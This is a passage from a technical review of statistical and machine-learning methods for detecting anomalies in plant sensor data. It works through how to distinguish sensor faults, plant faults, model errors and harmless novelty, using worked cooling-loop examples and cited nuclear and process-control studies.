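Distance from past data and violation of a learned relation are thus different signals, and neither is enough to identify the cause. The plant might reach (4, 4) because it is running at a higher power than ever before, or because it has lost some of its cooling and both points are heating up. A reading of (1.5, −1.5) could come from a faulty sensor, a blockage between the two points, or a bypass that someone has opened in a healthy plant. The reading (4, 4) is novel and only T² detects it, so *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison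 Problem in Process Control* (2026) is too narrow in describing T² as monitoring variation within known operating bounds and Q as the indicator of novel events. *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025) treats the two as complementary, with T² for readings far from the model's centre and Q for variation the model has not captured.

The distinction also depends on how many components the engineer keeps. If the engineer kept both components here, Q would always be zero and (1.5, −1.5) would have a T² of 225.

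It can be hard to tell which sensor is wrong. Suppose the true values are (0, 0), but sensor A has drifted and the reading is (3, 0). The model predicts (1.5, 1.5), midway between the two sensors' values, so the residuals are 1.5 for A and −1.5 for B, equal in size even though only A is faulty.

The NRC's *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment* has measures for both effects. Auto-sensitivity, S, is the share of a sensor's error that reappears in its own prediction, and cross-sensitivity measures how far the error affects the predictions for other sensors. An otherwise accurate model leaves a residual of

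r = (1 − S) × sensor error

In the example, S is 0.5, so the residual shows only half of the drift. With ten sensors that all follow one component equally, S would fall to 0.1. If S is 1, the prediction follows the faulty sensor completely and the residual stays at zero.

OperAItor ranks the variables by their contribution to T² and Q and passes the ranking to a separate diagnosis stage. Spillover between sensors can distort this ranking, and the diagnosis stage can again only choose from a fixed list of faults.

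### Averaging similar moments from the past

PCA assumes linear relationships between variables, which is often wrong for a plant. Similarity-based models don't make this assumption. They store snapshots of healthy operation and predict the current readings from the snapshots that most resemble them. According to a Nuclear Engineering International article by two employees of the supplier Curtiss-Wright, the company developed an early version in the late 1980s and tested it with Argonne at the Experimental Breeder Reactor II. Argonne later developed the Multivariate State Estimation Technique (MSET) and presented it with Florida Power in *Application of a model-based fault detection system to nuclear plant signals*.

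The NRC's review explains a closely related method, auto-associative kernel regression, in three steps:

1. Measure the distance d_i from the current reading x to each stored snapshot X_i.
2. Turn each distance into a weight, usually with a Gaussian curve: w_i = exp(−d_i²/2h²).
3. Predict the weighted average of the snapshots: x̂ = (w_1X_1 + … + w_nX_n)/(w_1 + … + w_n).

The bandwidth h determines how similar a snapshot must be to affect the prediction. If h is very small, only one or two snapshots affect the prediction, which then jumps as the plant's state changes. If h is very large, every prediction approaches the average of the whole memory. Engineers choose h by testing the model on healthy data kept out of the memory. MSET differs mainly in how it normalises the weights, and according to the review, the extra complexity has no clear advantage.

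For the two-sensor example, suppose the memory holds five snapshots, (−2, −2), (−1, −1), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and h is 1. For the reading (1.5, −1.5), the method predicts (0, 0), just as PCA does. For (4, 4), the snapshot (2, 2) receives over 99% of the weight, so the prediction is about (2, 2) and each sensor has a residual of about 2. PCA gave this reading no residual because it can extend a straight line beyond the training data. A weighted average always stays within the range of the stored snapshots. A large residual from a similarity-based model can therefore mean either that the sensors no longer follow their usual relation or that the plant has moved beyond its past range.

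This is why the training data have to cover the plant's future operating range. NRC lists this as one of the method's assumptions, along with error-free training data. Changes of power are also difficult to monitor because the matching ignores the order of events. A temperature that is normal ten minutes into a startup may be wrong an hour later, even if the other readings are similar. *On-Line Monitoring to Detect Sensor and Process Degradation under Normal Operational Transients* tests kernel regression during such changes. It notes that earlier studies validated this kind of monitoring for plants at steady full output, but that little evidence has been published for plants whose output follows demand.

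The method also takes a lot of work, because specialists choose the sensors and the healthy data, then review the flags. For this reason, good models tend to have only 20 to 30 sensors, according to the Curtiss-Wright paper.

### Autoencoders and forecasting networks

An autoencoder works like PCA but can also learn curved relations. Its narrow middle layer corresponds to PCA's retained components, and its reconstruction error corresponds to Q. It has no automatic counterpart to T², but engineers can measure distance within the middle layer. The NRC's review, completed in 2007, covers autoencoders but reports that the regulator then considered neural networks not predictable enough for key safety functions such as checking sensor calibration.

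Nasim, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical and Neural Network for Real Sensor-Data-Driven Anomaly Detection in Nuclear Applications*, tested a simple autoencoder on thermocouple readings from a furnace at Idaho National Laboratory. The 12,188 readings had no labelled anomalies, so the researchers added random spikes to 1% of them, about 122, and labelled the 101 larger ones as anomalies. The autoencoder found 97% of the labelled spikes. Of all its flags, 76% were correct, rising to 98.9% when the start-up period was excluded. That period made up less than 2% of the experiment but produced nearly all the false alarms. The test was fairly easy, because the spikes were sudden and the smaller ones weren't labelled, and it gives little evidence of how well the autoencoder would detect slow drift.

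Locating the fault is also difficult with an autoencoder. Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis (2025) explain in *Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data* that a large error in one sensor can spread to the reconstructions of the others, as in the two-sensor example. They also warn that the reconstruction error from a real fault can be no larger than normal variation. They worked with four radiation detectors at PUR-1, a research reactor at Purdue University. Their network has two attention mechanisms, which learn how much weight to give each sensor and each moment. They used these weights to identify which sensors were faulty and how long the fault lasted, including when several anomalies overlapped.

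An autoencoder receives the reading it has to reproduce, so it may copy a faulty value. A forecasting network predicts the next readings from earlier ones, and its predictions are compared with the measurements when they arrive, so a sudden fault can't affect the first prediction it is compared with. This protection is temporary. If the network uses the previous five hours of data and a sensor starts reading 2°C too high in the morning, all of that sensor's values in the input will be wrong by the afternoon, and the network may then predict the faulty readings accurately.

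Some networks combine the two approaches. Palo Verde, a nuclear plant in Arizona, developed an autoencoder that also uses past readings and can take in on/off signals, such as which pumps are running. Such signals might have helped the Cooper model when the plant was down to three fans, but only if the training data had included such periods. Curtiss-Wright, which was about to sell the Palo Verde software, reports that it identified two feedwater heater problems from 2017: a disconnected air hose on a control valve and a leaking tube. The tests used old data, and the company gives no false-alarm rate.

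### Accumulating evidence over time

A single large residual may be noise, while a small one that persists may be the start of a fault. The simplest remedy is to wait for repetition, so OperAItor confirms a fault only when T² or Q exceeds its threshold in three consecutive samples, half a minute apart. Samples from a plant are far from independent, which makes three false exceedances in a row more likely than the one in a million expected from independent samples that each have a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold. The disturbances in this simulator last 15 minutes, so one that pushes a statistic over its threshold can easily keep it there for three samples.

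The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1947, also takes the size of each residual into account. It compares two hypotheses: the residuals vary around zero, or they vary around a shifted mean M. Each new residual r changes a running score by

(M/σ²) × (r − M/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of normal residuals. The score is the logarithm of how much more probable the residuals so far are under the shifted mean than under zero. The test continues until the score reaches one of two bounds:

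lower bound = ln[β/(1 − α)]  (accept that the residuals are normal)

upper bound = ln[(1 − β)/α]  (raise a flag)

Here α is the accepted probability of a false alarm, and β is the accepted probability of a missed alarm. One of the NRC review's examples uses an α of 5% and a β of 10%, which give bounds of −2.25 and 2.89.

Suppose the residuals of a drywell temperature sensor have a standard deviation of 1°F, and a worn fan bearing raises the temperature by 1°F. A fixed threshold of 3°F would flag only about 2% of the readings. The sequential test, set to detect a 1°F shift, adds 0.5 to the score for each residual of exactly 1°F and raises a flag at the sixth. If the residuals are all exactly zero, it subtracts 0.5 for each one, accepts the sensor as normal after the fifth and resets the score to zero. Real residuals scatter, so the number of readings needed varies. Detecting a fall in temperature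 takes a second test, with −M in place of M.

The false-alarm probability, α, applies to each test, and the software starts a new test whenever it accepts a sensor as normal. At one reading a minute, it completes a few hundred tests a day on a single healthy sensor, so an α of 5% would produce several false flags a day. Reducing α to 0.1% raises the upper bound to 6.8, and the software then takes 14 readings instead of six to flag the same bearing fault.

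No other test with the same error probabilities needs fewer readings on average, but this holds only if the residuals are independent and follow the assumed distributions. If the river is unusually warm all afternoon, hundreds of residuals may share the same small error, and the test will count each as independent evidence. The NRC's review suggests running the test on healthy data with different values of M and choosing the one whose actual false-alarm rate is closest to α. This helps with noise, but if the model's predictions later become 1°F too low, the test will flag the healthy plant just as it flags the worn bearing.

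### Experience at operating plants

Power plants have used similarity-based monitoring for years. Automation World's *In Condition Monitoring, Earlier is Better* describes software at power plants in Alberta that checks the data every five minutes and puts significant deviations on a watch list for staff to investigate. Power Magazine reports that similar software at a utility in the American Midwest detected equipment abnormalities early enough for staff to correct them. At Palo Verde, a commercial version of MSET monitored all three reactors. According to the NRC, it detected the failures of a seal on a reactor coolant pump and a temperature sensor in the hot leg, the pipe that carries heated coolant out of the reactor vessel. These accounts don't include the number of false flags that staff had to investigate.

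A study of one feedwater pump gives a better idea of that cost, though it used past data. *Unsupervised Causal Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Saxena, Goldfarb and Clark, 2023) examined ten months of hourly data from an operating nuclear plant. During that time, staff on a routine round found that the pump was close to failure. The repair caused an unplanned outage less than a month before a planned one, so an earlier warning might have let the plant keep running until the planned outage.

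A forecasting network used five hours of data from 35 channels to predict the next two hours. It raised a flag only if the combined residuals exceeded a threshold and a few sensors accounted for an unusually large share of them. The first relevant flag came 5 days and 10 hours before the staff found the problem, but it soon disappeared. Flags became persistent 2 days and 18 hours before the discovery.

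The network produced 13 periods of alerts in the ten months. Six concerned the pump itself, mostly a shaft running off-centre. Three came from vibration sensors that were broken or had lost power. The other four came from staff adjusting the oxygen level in the feedwater. The researchers counted none of the 13 as false, since something unusual had happened each time. But they classed the oxygen alerts as late detections because the network reacted to the adjustment rather than to the oxygen problem behind it. These four were of no practical use to the operators, and plant experts suggested suppressing them.

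The network flagged 8 of 5,831 normal hours, a false-alarm rate of 0.14%, and 750 of 995 abnormal hours, a detection rate of 75%. The false-alarm rate is probably an underestimate because Saxena and colleagues ran the network on the whole ten months, including the normal periods they had trained it on. They also report a detection rate of 85% when they require alerts to persist for four hours. The number of abnormal hours flagged stayed at 750, but the rate rose because they assumed a later start to the fault, which reclassified 114 missed hours as normal.

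The plant had six unplanned outages or power reductions in this period, and the experts judged that only the pump failure could have been visible in the 35 channels. The claim that the network missed no relevant event therefore rests on one failure. The researchers call the work a proof of concept and "far from deployment".

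## Telling a wrong model from a faulty plant

The network that monitored the feedwater pump raised the same kind of flag for an off-centre shaft, a broken vibration sensor and a routine adjustment of the oxygen level. People who knew the plant had to tell them apart. The residual alone doesn't show whether the measurement or the prediction is wrong.

Four causes compete. A plant fault is a physical change that makes the plant behave wrongly, such as a pump losing flow. A sensor fault leaves the plant unharmed but makes a measurement untrue. A model error is a difference between the learned model and the healthy plant. In harmless novelty, the data are unlike anything in the training data, but the plant is healthy and the model's predictions and advice remain right. The faults and errors add up in the residual:

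r = f + b − e + noise

Here f is the amount by which a plant fault has moved the true value, and b is the sensor's error. The prediction error, e, is the prediction minus the value a healthy plant would have under present conditions. The monitoring software has only the residual, r, so a residual of 4 could come from f = 4, b = 4, e = −4 or any combination in which f + b − e = 4. Harmless novelty has no separate term. It triggers detectors that measure distance from past data, or it produces a residual because nobody has entered the new conditions into the model.

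### Four explanations for four degrees

Imagine a machine that gives off 840 kW of heat to a cooling loop. Each second, 10 kg of water enters at 60°C. It takes 4.2 kJ to warm a kilogram of water by one degree, so the model calculates

temperature rise = 840 / (10 × 4.2) = 20°C

and predicts 80°C at the outlet. The thermometer there reads 84°C. The software takes the heat load from the production schedule and the flow from a single meter. The table gives four situations that would produce exactly these data.

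| What has happened | True heat load | True flow | True heat capacity | True outlet temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault: the thermometer reads 4°C too high | 840 kW | 10 kg/s | 4.2 kJ/kg°C | 80°C |
| Plant fault: the flow has fallen, and the flow meter is stuck at its old value | 840 kW | 8.3 kg/s | 4.2 kJ/kg°C | 84°C |
| Healthy new load: production has risen, but the schedule is out of date | 1,008 kW | 10 kg/s | 4.2 kJ/kg°C | 84°C |
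| Model error: staff have switched to an approved antifreeze mixture, but the model learned from plain water | 840 kW | 10 kg/s | 3.5 kJ/kg°C | 84°C |

In every case the software receives 840, 10 and 84, so no analysis of these three numbers can identify the cause. Depending on the cause, the right response is to recalibrate the thermometer, restore the flow, update the schedule or refit the model. An operator who recalibrates the thermometer while the pump is losing flow removes the only sign of the problem.

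A second outlet thermometer separates the sensor fault from the other three causes, since it would read 80°C in that case and 84°C in the rest. A clamp-on flow meter identifies the lost flow, because it would read 8.3 kg/s only in that case. A power meter on the machine does the same for the new load. Together, the instruments distinguish every pair in the table, but none detects the model error directly. Engineers would infer it once the temperature, flow and load had all proved correct, and a coolant sample would confirm it. Elimination is reliable only if the list of causes is complete. A cause missing from the list would also remain after all three checks, and the engineers might then refit a model that was right.

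Causes can also combine. A thermometer that reads 2°C too high and a flow of 9.1 kg/s would together produce a reading of 84°C. An engineer who found the biased thermometer and stopped looking would miss the drop in flow.

Ordinary changes in production can partly make up for a missing instrument. At half load, 420 kW, the model predicts 70°C. The biased thermometer would read 74°C, still four degrees too high, whereas the reduced flow and the antifreeze would each give 72°C. Comparing residuals at different loads therefore helps identify a constant sensor error, but it can't distinguish the reduced flow from the antifreeze.

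### How much one sensor can reveal over time

Watching the same thermometer for longer doesn't necessarily show whether the temperature has changed or the thermometer is misreading. Klymenko (2026), in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, proves this for a sensor whose reading is the true value plus a bias plus noise. Adding four degrees to either the true temperature or the bias gives the same sum, and the noise is the same in both cases. The readings therefore have identical distributions, so no statistical test on them can do better than guessing. The same argument applies to a slow drift.

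Physical limits are one way to tell an instrument fault from a real change in the plant. If the water in the loop can warm by at most 0.5°C a second, a jump of 4°C within one second must come from the instrument. A rise of the same size that takes eight seconds or longer could be real.

A sensor that measures how fast the quantity is changing offers another check. Adding up its readings over time shows how far the true value has moved since a given moment. If the thermometer's reading has risen by four degrees and this sum is still near zero, the thermometer has drifted. The noise in the sum grows only with the square root of time, while a steady drift grows in proportion to time, so the drift eventually stands out.

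Klymenko tested a program that uses a set of classical detectors on a simulated tank and a simulated heated vessel, with 2,942 artificial events of 13 types. The program had to attribute each event to a change in the process, a failing instrument or corruption of the data on the way to the software, such as the resending of old values. With one sensor, it detected 96.3% of the events and attributed 91.2% of those correctly. Many faults have a distinctive pattern. For example, a stuck sensor repeats its last value, and a failing one often becomes noisy. Sensor drift has no such pattern, and the program attributed only 2 of the 207 drifts it detected to the instrument and 176 to process changes. When a rate sensor was added, the program correctly attributed 198 of 213 drifts, and correct attribution across all event types rose to 99.0%.

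The simulation generously assumed that no instrument or data fault could affect the rate sensor. When Klymenko injected the same types of event into recordings from a real water-circulation rig, without a rate sensor, the program attributed 84.5% of the detected events correctly. The category "process change" includes both the lost flow and the healthy new load from the cooling loop, so even if the program attributed every event correctly, the operator would still have to find out whether something was wrong with the plant.

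### Methods that decide in advance whom to blame

Many published methods avoid the problem by assuming that either the model or the plant is correct. Mertens and Denil (2025), in *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins*, take the checks engineers run on a simulation model before using it and run them continuously on a gantry crane of the kind used in ports. When the crane and its digital twin diverge, they re-estimate the twin's parameters from past data. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) automates this response for additive manufacturing, using an alarm that pauses monitoring and starts retraining.

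In fault diagnosis, engineers usually make the opposite choice. *Data-Driven Supervision of a Thermal-Hydraulic Process Towards a Physics-Based Digital Twin* (2026) compares a physical flow system with its simulation and attributes any difference beyond noise and approximation error to a component that no longer matches its design values. Given the same four-degree difference, one group of engineers would retrain the model and the other would look for a damaged component.

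Both habits are defensible in their own setting. Mertens and Denil want the twin to follow the crane through wear, maintenance and misuse, and the operator needs an accurate model of the worn crane to plan its next movement. But once the twin has adapted to the wear, the residual returns to zero and the wear shows only in the changed parameters. If re-estimation lowers a heat-transfer coefficient by 15%, for example, the cause is probably fouling, and somebody should look at the change before the software accepts it.

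Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams*, warn that a program that adapts automatically to every change in its data may adapt to a failure. In a steel-rolling mill, the forces and speeds change normally when a new product is rolled, and a failing bearing can change the data in much the same way. Their method also adapts, but it then shows an expert how the importance of each sensor in the anomaly detector has changed. In their example, the motor current, which experts regard as the key sign of bearing wear, begins to push the detector's output in an unexpected direction when the failure starts. The expert checks the raw signal and the repair history before deciding whether the change is a failure. The data came from a simulator based on measurements at a Polish steel company, and the example shows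 how the display might help someone who already knows which sensor to watch.

Simulation can hide this problem. In *An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (2026), the aircraft and its twin are two runs of the same simulator, with identical starting conditions, autopilot settings and random noise. Without a fault, the residual is exactly zero, so any other value is due to the fault alone. In the terms used above, e is zero by construction. High diagnostic accuracy in this setup therefore shows how well the method tells faults apart, but not whether it can tell a fault from a model error.

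In *Fault Detection via Autoencoder Latent Space Differences*, Luna Villagómez, Mahyar and Mahalec tested what happens when e is not zero. They ran a simulated chemical reactor alongside a reference model and passed the data from both through the same autoencoder. The detector compares the compressed values from the autoencoder's middle layer. When the model had the wrong heat-transfer coefficient, these values differed even in healthy operation, so they subtracted the usual offset and looked for further changes. In separate tests, they introduced fouling that grew steadily over 2,000 minutes and a sudden 0.5°C error in a temperature sensor.

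| Heat-transfer coefficient of the plant | Time to detect fouling | Time to detect sensor error |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in the model | 102.5 min | 8.5 min |
| 10% higher than in the model | 150.5 min | 9.0 min |
| 15% lower than in the model | 442.5 min | 12.5 min |

They conclude that the method performs well despite the mismatch. That is fair for the sudden sensor error, since the detector waits 7.5 minutes for confirmation in any case. The fouling result is much less convincing. In the worst case, one of the plant's compressed values had reached 7.6 times its ordinary limit of three standard deviations before the detector reacted. A simple limit on that value would have detected the fouling earlier, without a reference model.

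Subtracting the offset also works only if the plant was healthy when the engineers measured the offset and if the offset stays constant. In the cooling loop with antifreeze, the offset is 4°C at full load but 2°C at half load. A program that always subtracted 4°C would create a residual of −2°C whenever production dropped to half load.

### Comparing the plant with its twin and with its own past

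Gao, Park and Easwaran (2021), in *An anomaly detection framework for digital twin driven cyber-physical systems*, consider the digital twin a possible source of anomalies, along with the plant and its sensors. Their framework compares the plant with the twin and, separately, with its own past behavior. It doesn't require full knowledge of the twin's internal model, so engineers could use it with a twin bought from a supplier.

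The twin comparison begins with a mixture model, which describes a distribution as the sum of several simpler ones. A mixture suits the differences between a plant and its twin because they may cluster around one value at full power and another at part load. A difference that is improbable under the mixture gets a high strangeness score.

The framework converts each score into a conformal p-value. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the new score's rank among earlier ones. It is the share of all scores, including the new one, that are at least as large as the new score. If engineers have 99 scores from healthy operation and a new score exceeds them all, its p-value is 1/100, or 0.01. When nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. Unlike the theoretical limits for T² and Q, the calculation makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

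A martingale then accumulates the evidence. In the usual explanation, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The power martingale, which Gao and colleagues use, multiplies the gambler's wealth after each reading by

ε × p^(ε − 1)

where ε is a number between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. The bet is fair, because the factor averages exactly 1 when all p-values are equally likely. Three readings in a row with a p-value of 0.01 would raise the wealth to 125.

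In a fair game, the probability that the wealth ever reaches c times its starting value is at most 1/c (Ville's inequality). A threshold of 100 therefore keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm at or below 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. The sequential probability ratio test described earlier gives a weaker guarantee because its false-alarm probability applies anew each time the test restarts.

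This guarantee requires exchangeable data, meaning that the readings would be equally probable in any order. Plant data rarely meet this condition, because neighbouring readings tend to share the same small errors. These shared errors can cause false alarms in the gambler's test, as they can in the sequential test. Engineers can reduce the effect by sampling less often, but they still need to check the actual false-alarm rate on healthy data.

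A different problem is that long quiet periods delay detection. With ε = 0.5, an ordinary healthy reading shrinks the wealth by about 18% on average (in the geometric sense). After 100 healthy readings, a simple power martingale would typically need 15 readings with a p-value of 0.01 to reach the threshold of 100, compared with three at the start. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes a further delay that occurs when new scores join the pool used for ranking, because readings from after the change gradually make later ones rank as normal. Keeping a fixed reference set prevents this but requires a correction for the set's limited size. Even with a fixed set, an existing version of the method took about nine times as long to react when the change came after 4,000 normal samples, which a plant can easily produce before anything breaks.

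Gao and colleagues compare recent readings with the plant's past using a hidden Markov model, without involving the twin. The model represents the plant as moving between states that can't be observed directly, each with its own typical readings and probabilities of moving to other states. After training on the plant's record, the model can calculate how probable a recent sequence of readings is. It can therefore flag readings that are individually ordinary but occur in an order the plant has never shown.

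A decision table combines the two results and assigns the anomaly to a sensor, the twin or the plant. For example, if the cooling loop's outlet has always been at 84°C under these conditions but the twin predicts 80°C, the twin is probably wrong. If the outlet used to be at 80°C, the cause is more likely to be physical. A biased thermometer or a loss of flow could each make the reading differ from past readings, so telling them apart requires evidence from other variables, such as the temperature further downstream.

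Gao and colleagues tested the framework on the Tennessee Eastman process and report that it can detect and classify anomalies in the plant, the sensors and the twin, even when a certain combination of them occurs at once. Combinations matter because a wrong model may go unnoticed for months, long enough for a sensor to fail as well.

To test errors in the twin, they emulated a twin that lacked one of the plant's modes by swapping the disturbed and undisturbed data, so that the undisturbed run stood for the plant and the disturbed run for the twin. The two then disagree, but the plant is behaving as it always has. The test therefore leaves out the usual case, in which a real twin lacks a mode because the plant has started behaving in a new way.

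If the machine in the cooling loop runs at 1,008 kW for the first time, the twin's predictions will not match the plant's readings, because the twin has no such mode. The hidden Markov model will also give the readings a low probability, because the mode is missing from the plant's record. A loss of flow would produce the same two results, so the framework cannot tell the two cases apart. It would probably classify a healthy mode that is missing from both the twin and the record as a plant fault. The exchanged data cannot reveal this weakness, because the history check always passes on that data.

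A faulty plant can also be mistaken for a wrong model. If a heat exchanger was already fouled when the plant's record began, the hidden Markov model learned the fouled condition as normal. The plant's readings would then differ from a correct twin's predictions but match the plant's past, so the twin would wrongly appear to be at fault. The comparison with the past is most useful when the record is long, covers many modes and comes from a plant that somebody has inspected.

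Prinster and colleagues also use a pair of tests to find the cause of an alarm, although their main example is a model that predicts sepsis in hospital patients. One test monitors only the model's inputs, and the other monitors its prediction errors. If the inputs shift mildly, the program adjusts and raises no alarm. If they move far beyond the training data, it raises an alarm because the model has no relevant examples. If the errors grow while the inputs look ordinary, it attributes the errors to a change in the relation between inputs and outputs.

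That last diagnosis would be correct for the cooling loop but not very specific, because the recorded load and flow are ordinary and the outlet temperature is off whichever row of the table is true. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) also distinguishes a change in the inputs from a change in the relation, and lists ageing equipment, degrading sensors and new operating regimes among the possible causes of drift. A statistical test can thus show an engineer which part of the model to examine, but it doesn't identify the physical cause.

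### Re-estimating the model from routine data

Process control engineers have long worked on a narrower version of the problem. Many plants use model predictive control, in which a controller uses a model of the plant to predict the effects of possible actions and chooses the best one. When control deteriorates, the model may have become wrong, or the disturbances may have become more severe. Refitting the model requires a costly experiment, so engineers want to avoid it when the model is still accurate.

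Lu, Forbes and colleagues, in *Support Vector Machine Approach for Model-Plant Mismatch Detection*, estimate the two parts separately. They write the measured output y at time t as

y(t) = G u(t) + H w(t)

where u is the input that the controller sets and w is a series of random shocks. G describes how the plant responds to the input, and H describes how the shocks turn into the fluctuations that the sensors measure. A change in G is model-plant mismatch and may justify an experiment. A change in H alone does not.

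Estimating G from routine data is harder than it looks, because the controller reacts to the output. In the cooling loop, a controller that opens the valve whenever the water gets hot would produce a record in which high flows accompany high temperatures. A careless fit could conclude that more water makes the loop hotter. Many earlier methods therefore rely on deliberate test signals, which disturb production. Lu and colleagues avoid them in four steps:

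1. Fit a long, general equation that predicts the current output from many past outputs and inputs. Part of this equation gives an estimate of H.
2. Use that estimate to filter the noise pattern out of the inputs and outputs, then fit G to the filtered data. The researchers prove that with enough data this converges on the true G, even if nobody knows the form of the noise beforehand.
3. Repeat both steps in overlapping windows from a period when the controller's model was known to be good. The estimates scatter because the data are noisy, and a one-class support vector machine, a method that learns the outline of a single group of examples, draws a boundary around them.
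4. Repeat the estimation in new windows, and raise an alarm if nearly all the recent estimates lie outside the boundary. The noise estimates have a separate boundary and alarm.

Step 3 uses a boundary because routine data contain little information about G. A single estimate may differ from the controller's model by chance, so comparing the two directly would produce misleading alarms.

Lu and colleagues tried the method on a simulated paper machine, where the flow of pulp controls the dry weight of the paper. In a 15-hour simulation, they changed the noise after seven hours and doubled the plant's gain, the size of its response to a given change in flow, after 11 hours. Both changes made the paper's weight fluctuate more. The first change set off the noise alarm, but the mismatch alarm did not go off until the gain changed. In a larger simulation with three inputs and three outputs, the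 method also identified which individual responses had changed.

The alarm is slow. Each estimate uses two hours of data, a new one arrives every five minutes, and 95% of the estimates from the past two hours must lie outside the boundary. An alarm therefore comes at least 110 minutes after the first estimate outside the boundary. This delay is acceptable for deciding whether to refit a controller, but a machine that has lost part of its cooling may overheat sooner.

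The method also assumes that the training period is free of mismatch, that the plant is stable without its controller, and that engineers know roughly how long the plant takes to respond. The controller must be complex enough for its ordinary actions to reveal the plant's behaviour. If the response is weak compared with the noise, uncertainty in the estimate can hide a real change. Training data are scarce because a paper machine may switch to a new grade of paper every day. The researchers therefore generate artificial estimates around the few real ones and widen their spread by a factor that the engineer chooses. A larger factor reduces false alarms but makes the detector less sensitive.

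For an advisory system, the word "mismatch" can mislead because it covers both plant faults and model errors. Lu and colleagues created the mismatch by changing the simulated plant while leaving the controller's model alone. A damaged valve that doubled the response would raise the same alarm as a harmless change of raw material. The method separates a changed response from changed noise, but it does not determine whether the plant or the model should be corrected. This hardly matters to a control engineer, because the controller needs a new model either way, but an operator still needs to know whether the valve is broken.

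### Physical balances and redundant sensors

All these statistical comparisons depend on the past behavior of the plant or the model. Conservation laws provide evidence that doesn't depend on past data, because the mass and energy that enter a closed part of the plant must leave it or accumulate inside.

The cooling loop may pass its heat to a second circuit, where 20 kg of water a second warms by 10°C, which corresponds to 840 kW. The readings in the first circuit imply 1,008 kW, because the water there seems to warm by 24°C. If a power meter on the machine also reads 840 kW, two independent measurements contradict the first circuit's instruments, and it is no longer plausible that the plant is healthy and carrying a new load. If the second circuit had warmed by 12°C, the load really would be 1,008 kW. Engineers call this kind of check analytical redundancy, because a calculation takes the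 place of a duplicate sensor.

The balance still leaves the biased thermometer, the reduced flow and the antifreeze as possible explanations. A duplicate thermometer would help, but if the two disagree, the operator knows only that at least one is wrong. With three, the operator can take a majority vote, as long as the thermometers don't share a cause of failure such as a bad calibration.

A heat balance is also a model, but it makes only a few assumptions, and engineers can check each one. The calculation above assumes that no heat escapes through the pipes, that temperatures are steady and that the heat capacity is right. During startup, the metal of a healthy plant absorbs heat, so the balance won't close until the metal has warmed up. If the loop contains antifreeze, the balance has the same error as the learned model, so it can't independently confirm that model's prediction.

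*A digital twin approach to system-level fault detection and diagnosis*, by a team from Argonne National Laboratory, an engineering firm and a utility, provides some evidence from an operating nuclear plant. It examines the high-pressure feedwater system, which heats water on its way to the steam supply. The plant had too few sensors to monitor two of the heaters directly. The researchers used physical equations to calculate the missing quantities, which they call virtual sensors, so they could model how each heater should perform. Their program detected an abnormal event in the utility's data from just after a startup and attributed it to the two heaters. The plant operator later confirmed what the researchers describe as a double-blind diagnosis.

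This confirmation is stronger evidence than many correct answers on a simulator, because the researchers had not created the fault. However, it is only one event, and the fault was in the plant. The program also distinguished several sensor faults, but the researchers had simulated those. Neither part of the study tested whether the program would detect errors in its own equations.

*Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed, 2026) gives a clearer measure of how much the physical equations contribute. It simulates four oil wells with 15 instruments and 12 physical relations between them, such as the requirement that the flows from the four wells add up to the total. It fits the constants in these relations to normal data, then uses a classifier on the residuals to decide whether a deviation came from a failing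 sensor, heat and dust, or an attacker altering the data.

The classifier scored 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over these three causes and normal operation. It scored 0.58 with raw sensor data and no twin, and 0.77 with a purely learned twin, which predicted each sensor's reading from the others. Adding the learned twin to the physical relations made no measurable difference. The simulator followed equations of the same form as the physical relations, which gave them an advantage they would not have in a real oilfield.

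Waiting six hours after the alarm improved the diagnosis. The share of detected sensor faults that the classifier attributed correctly rose from 74% to 79%, and the share of detected attacks rose from 42% to 73%. An attack often looked like a failing sensor at first, and the alarm relied on only a few hours of data. Gradual sensor drift remained difficult, as in Klymenko's tests. The classifier recognised only 48% of the time windows in which the drift was large enough to be observable.

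In the most relevant test, the researchers moved the system to a new simulated site with different wells, a warmer climate and noisier instruments. Before they refitted the twin, false alarms rose from 0.03 to 0.55 a day, the score fell to 0.15, and the classifier labelled every alarm an attack. The twin did not match the new site, but the classifier had no label for an error in the twin. After the researchers refitted the twin to 60 normal three-day episodes from the new site, the score recovered to 0.83.

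That repair worked because the simulator guaranteed that the 60 episodes were normal. At a real site, somebody would have to establish this from inspections, calibrated instruments or maintenance records before refitting.

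## When novelty is harmless

Plants often enter new conditions when nothing is wrong. A summer may be hotter than any in the record, or the plant may start making a new product. A detector that measures distance from past data will flag many such changes, and each flag takes an operator's time. Novelty is harmless if the plant is healthy and the model is still accurate enough to give the same advice as a perfect model. In terms of the residual, this means that the plant fault f and the sensor error b are zero, and the prediction error e stays within a tolerance.

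How much prediction error is acceptable depends on how the prediction is used. An error of 2°C hardly matters to an operator who only wants to know whether a temperature is rising, but it could take up most of the margin when the system recommends a load predicted to keep the temperature 3°C below its limit.

### Familiar data and accurate models

A model can be right or wrong on both familiar and new data. The table gives an example of each of the four combinations. The Cooper case is real, and the other three are invented.

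| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar data** | The cooling loop carries its usual 840 kW. The model predicts 80°C at the outlet, and the water is at 80°C. | A distillation column receives feed with a new impurity. Its temperatures, pressures and flows look ordinary, but the model overestimates the purity of the product. |
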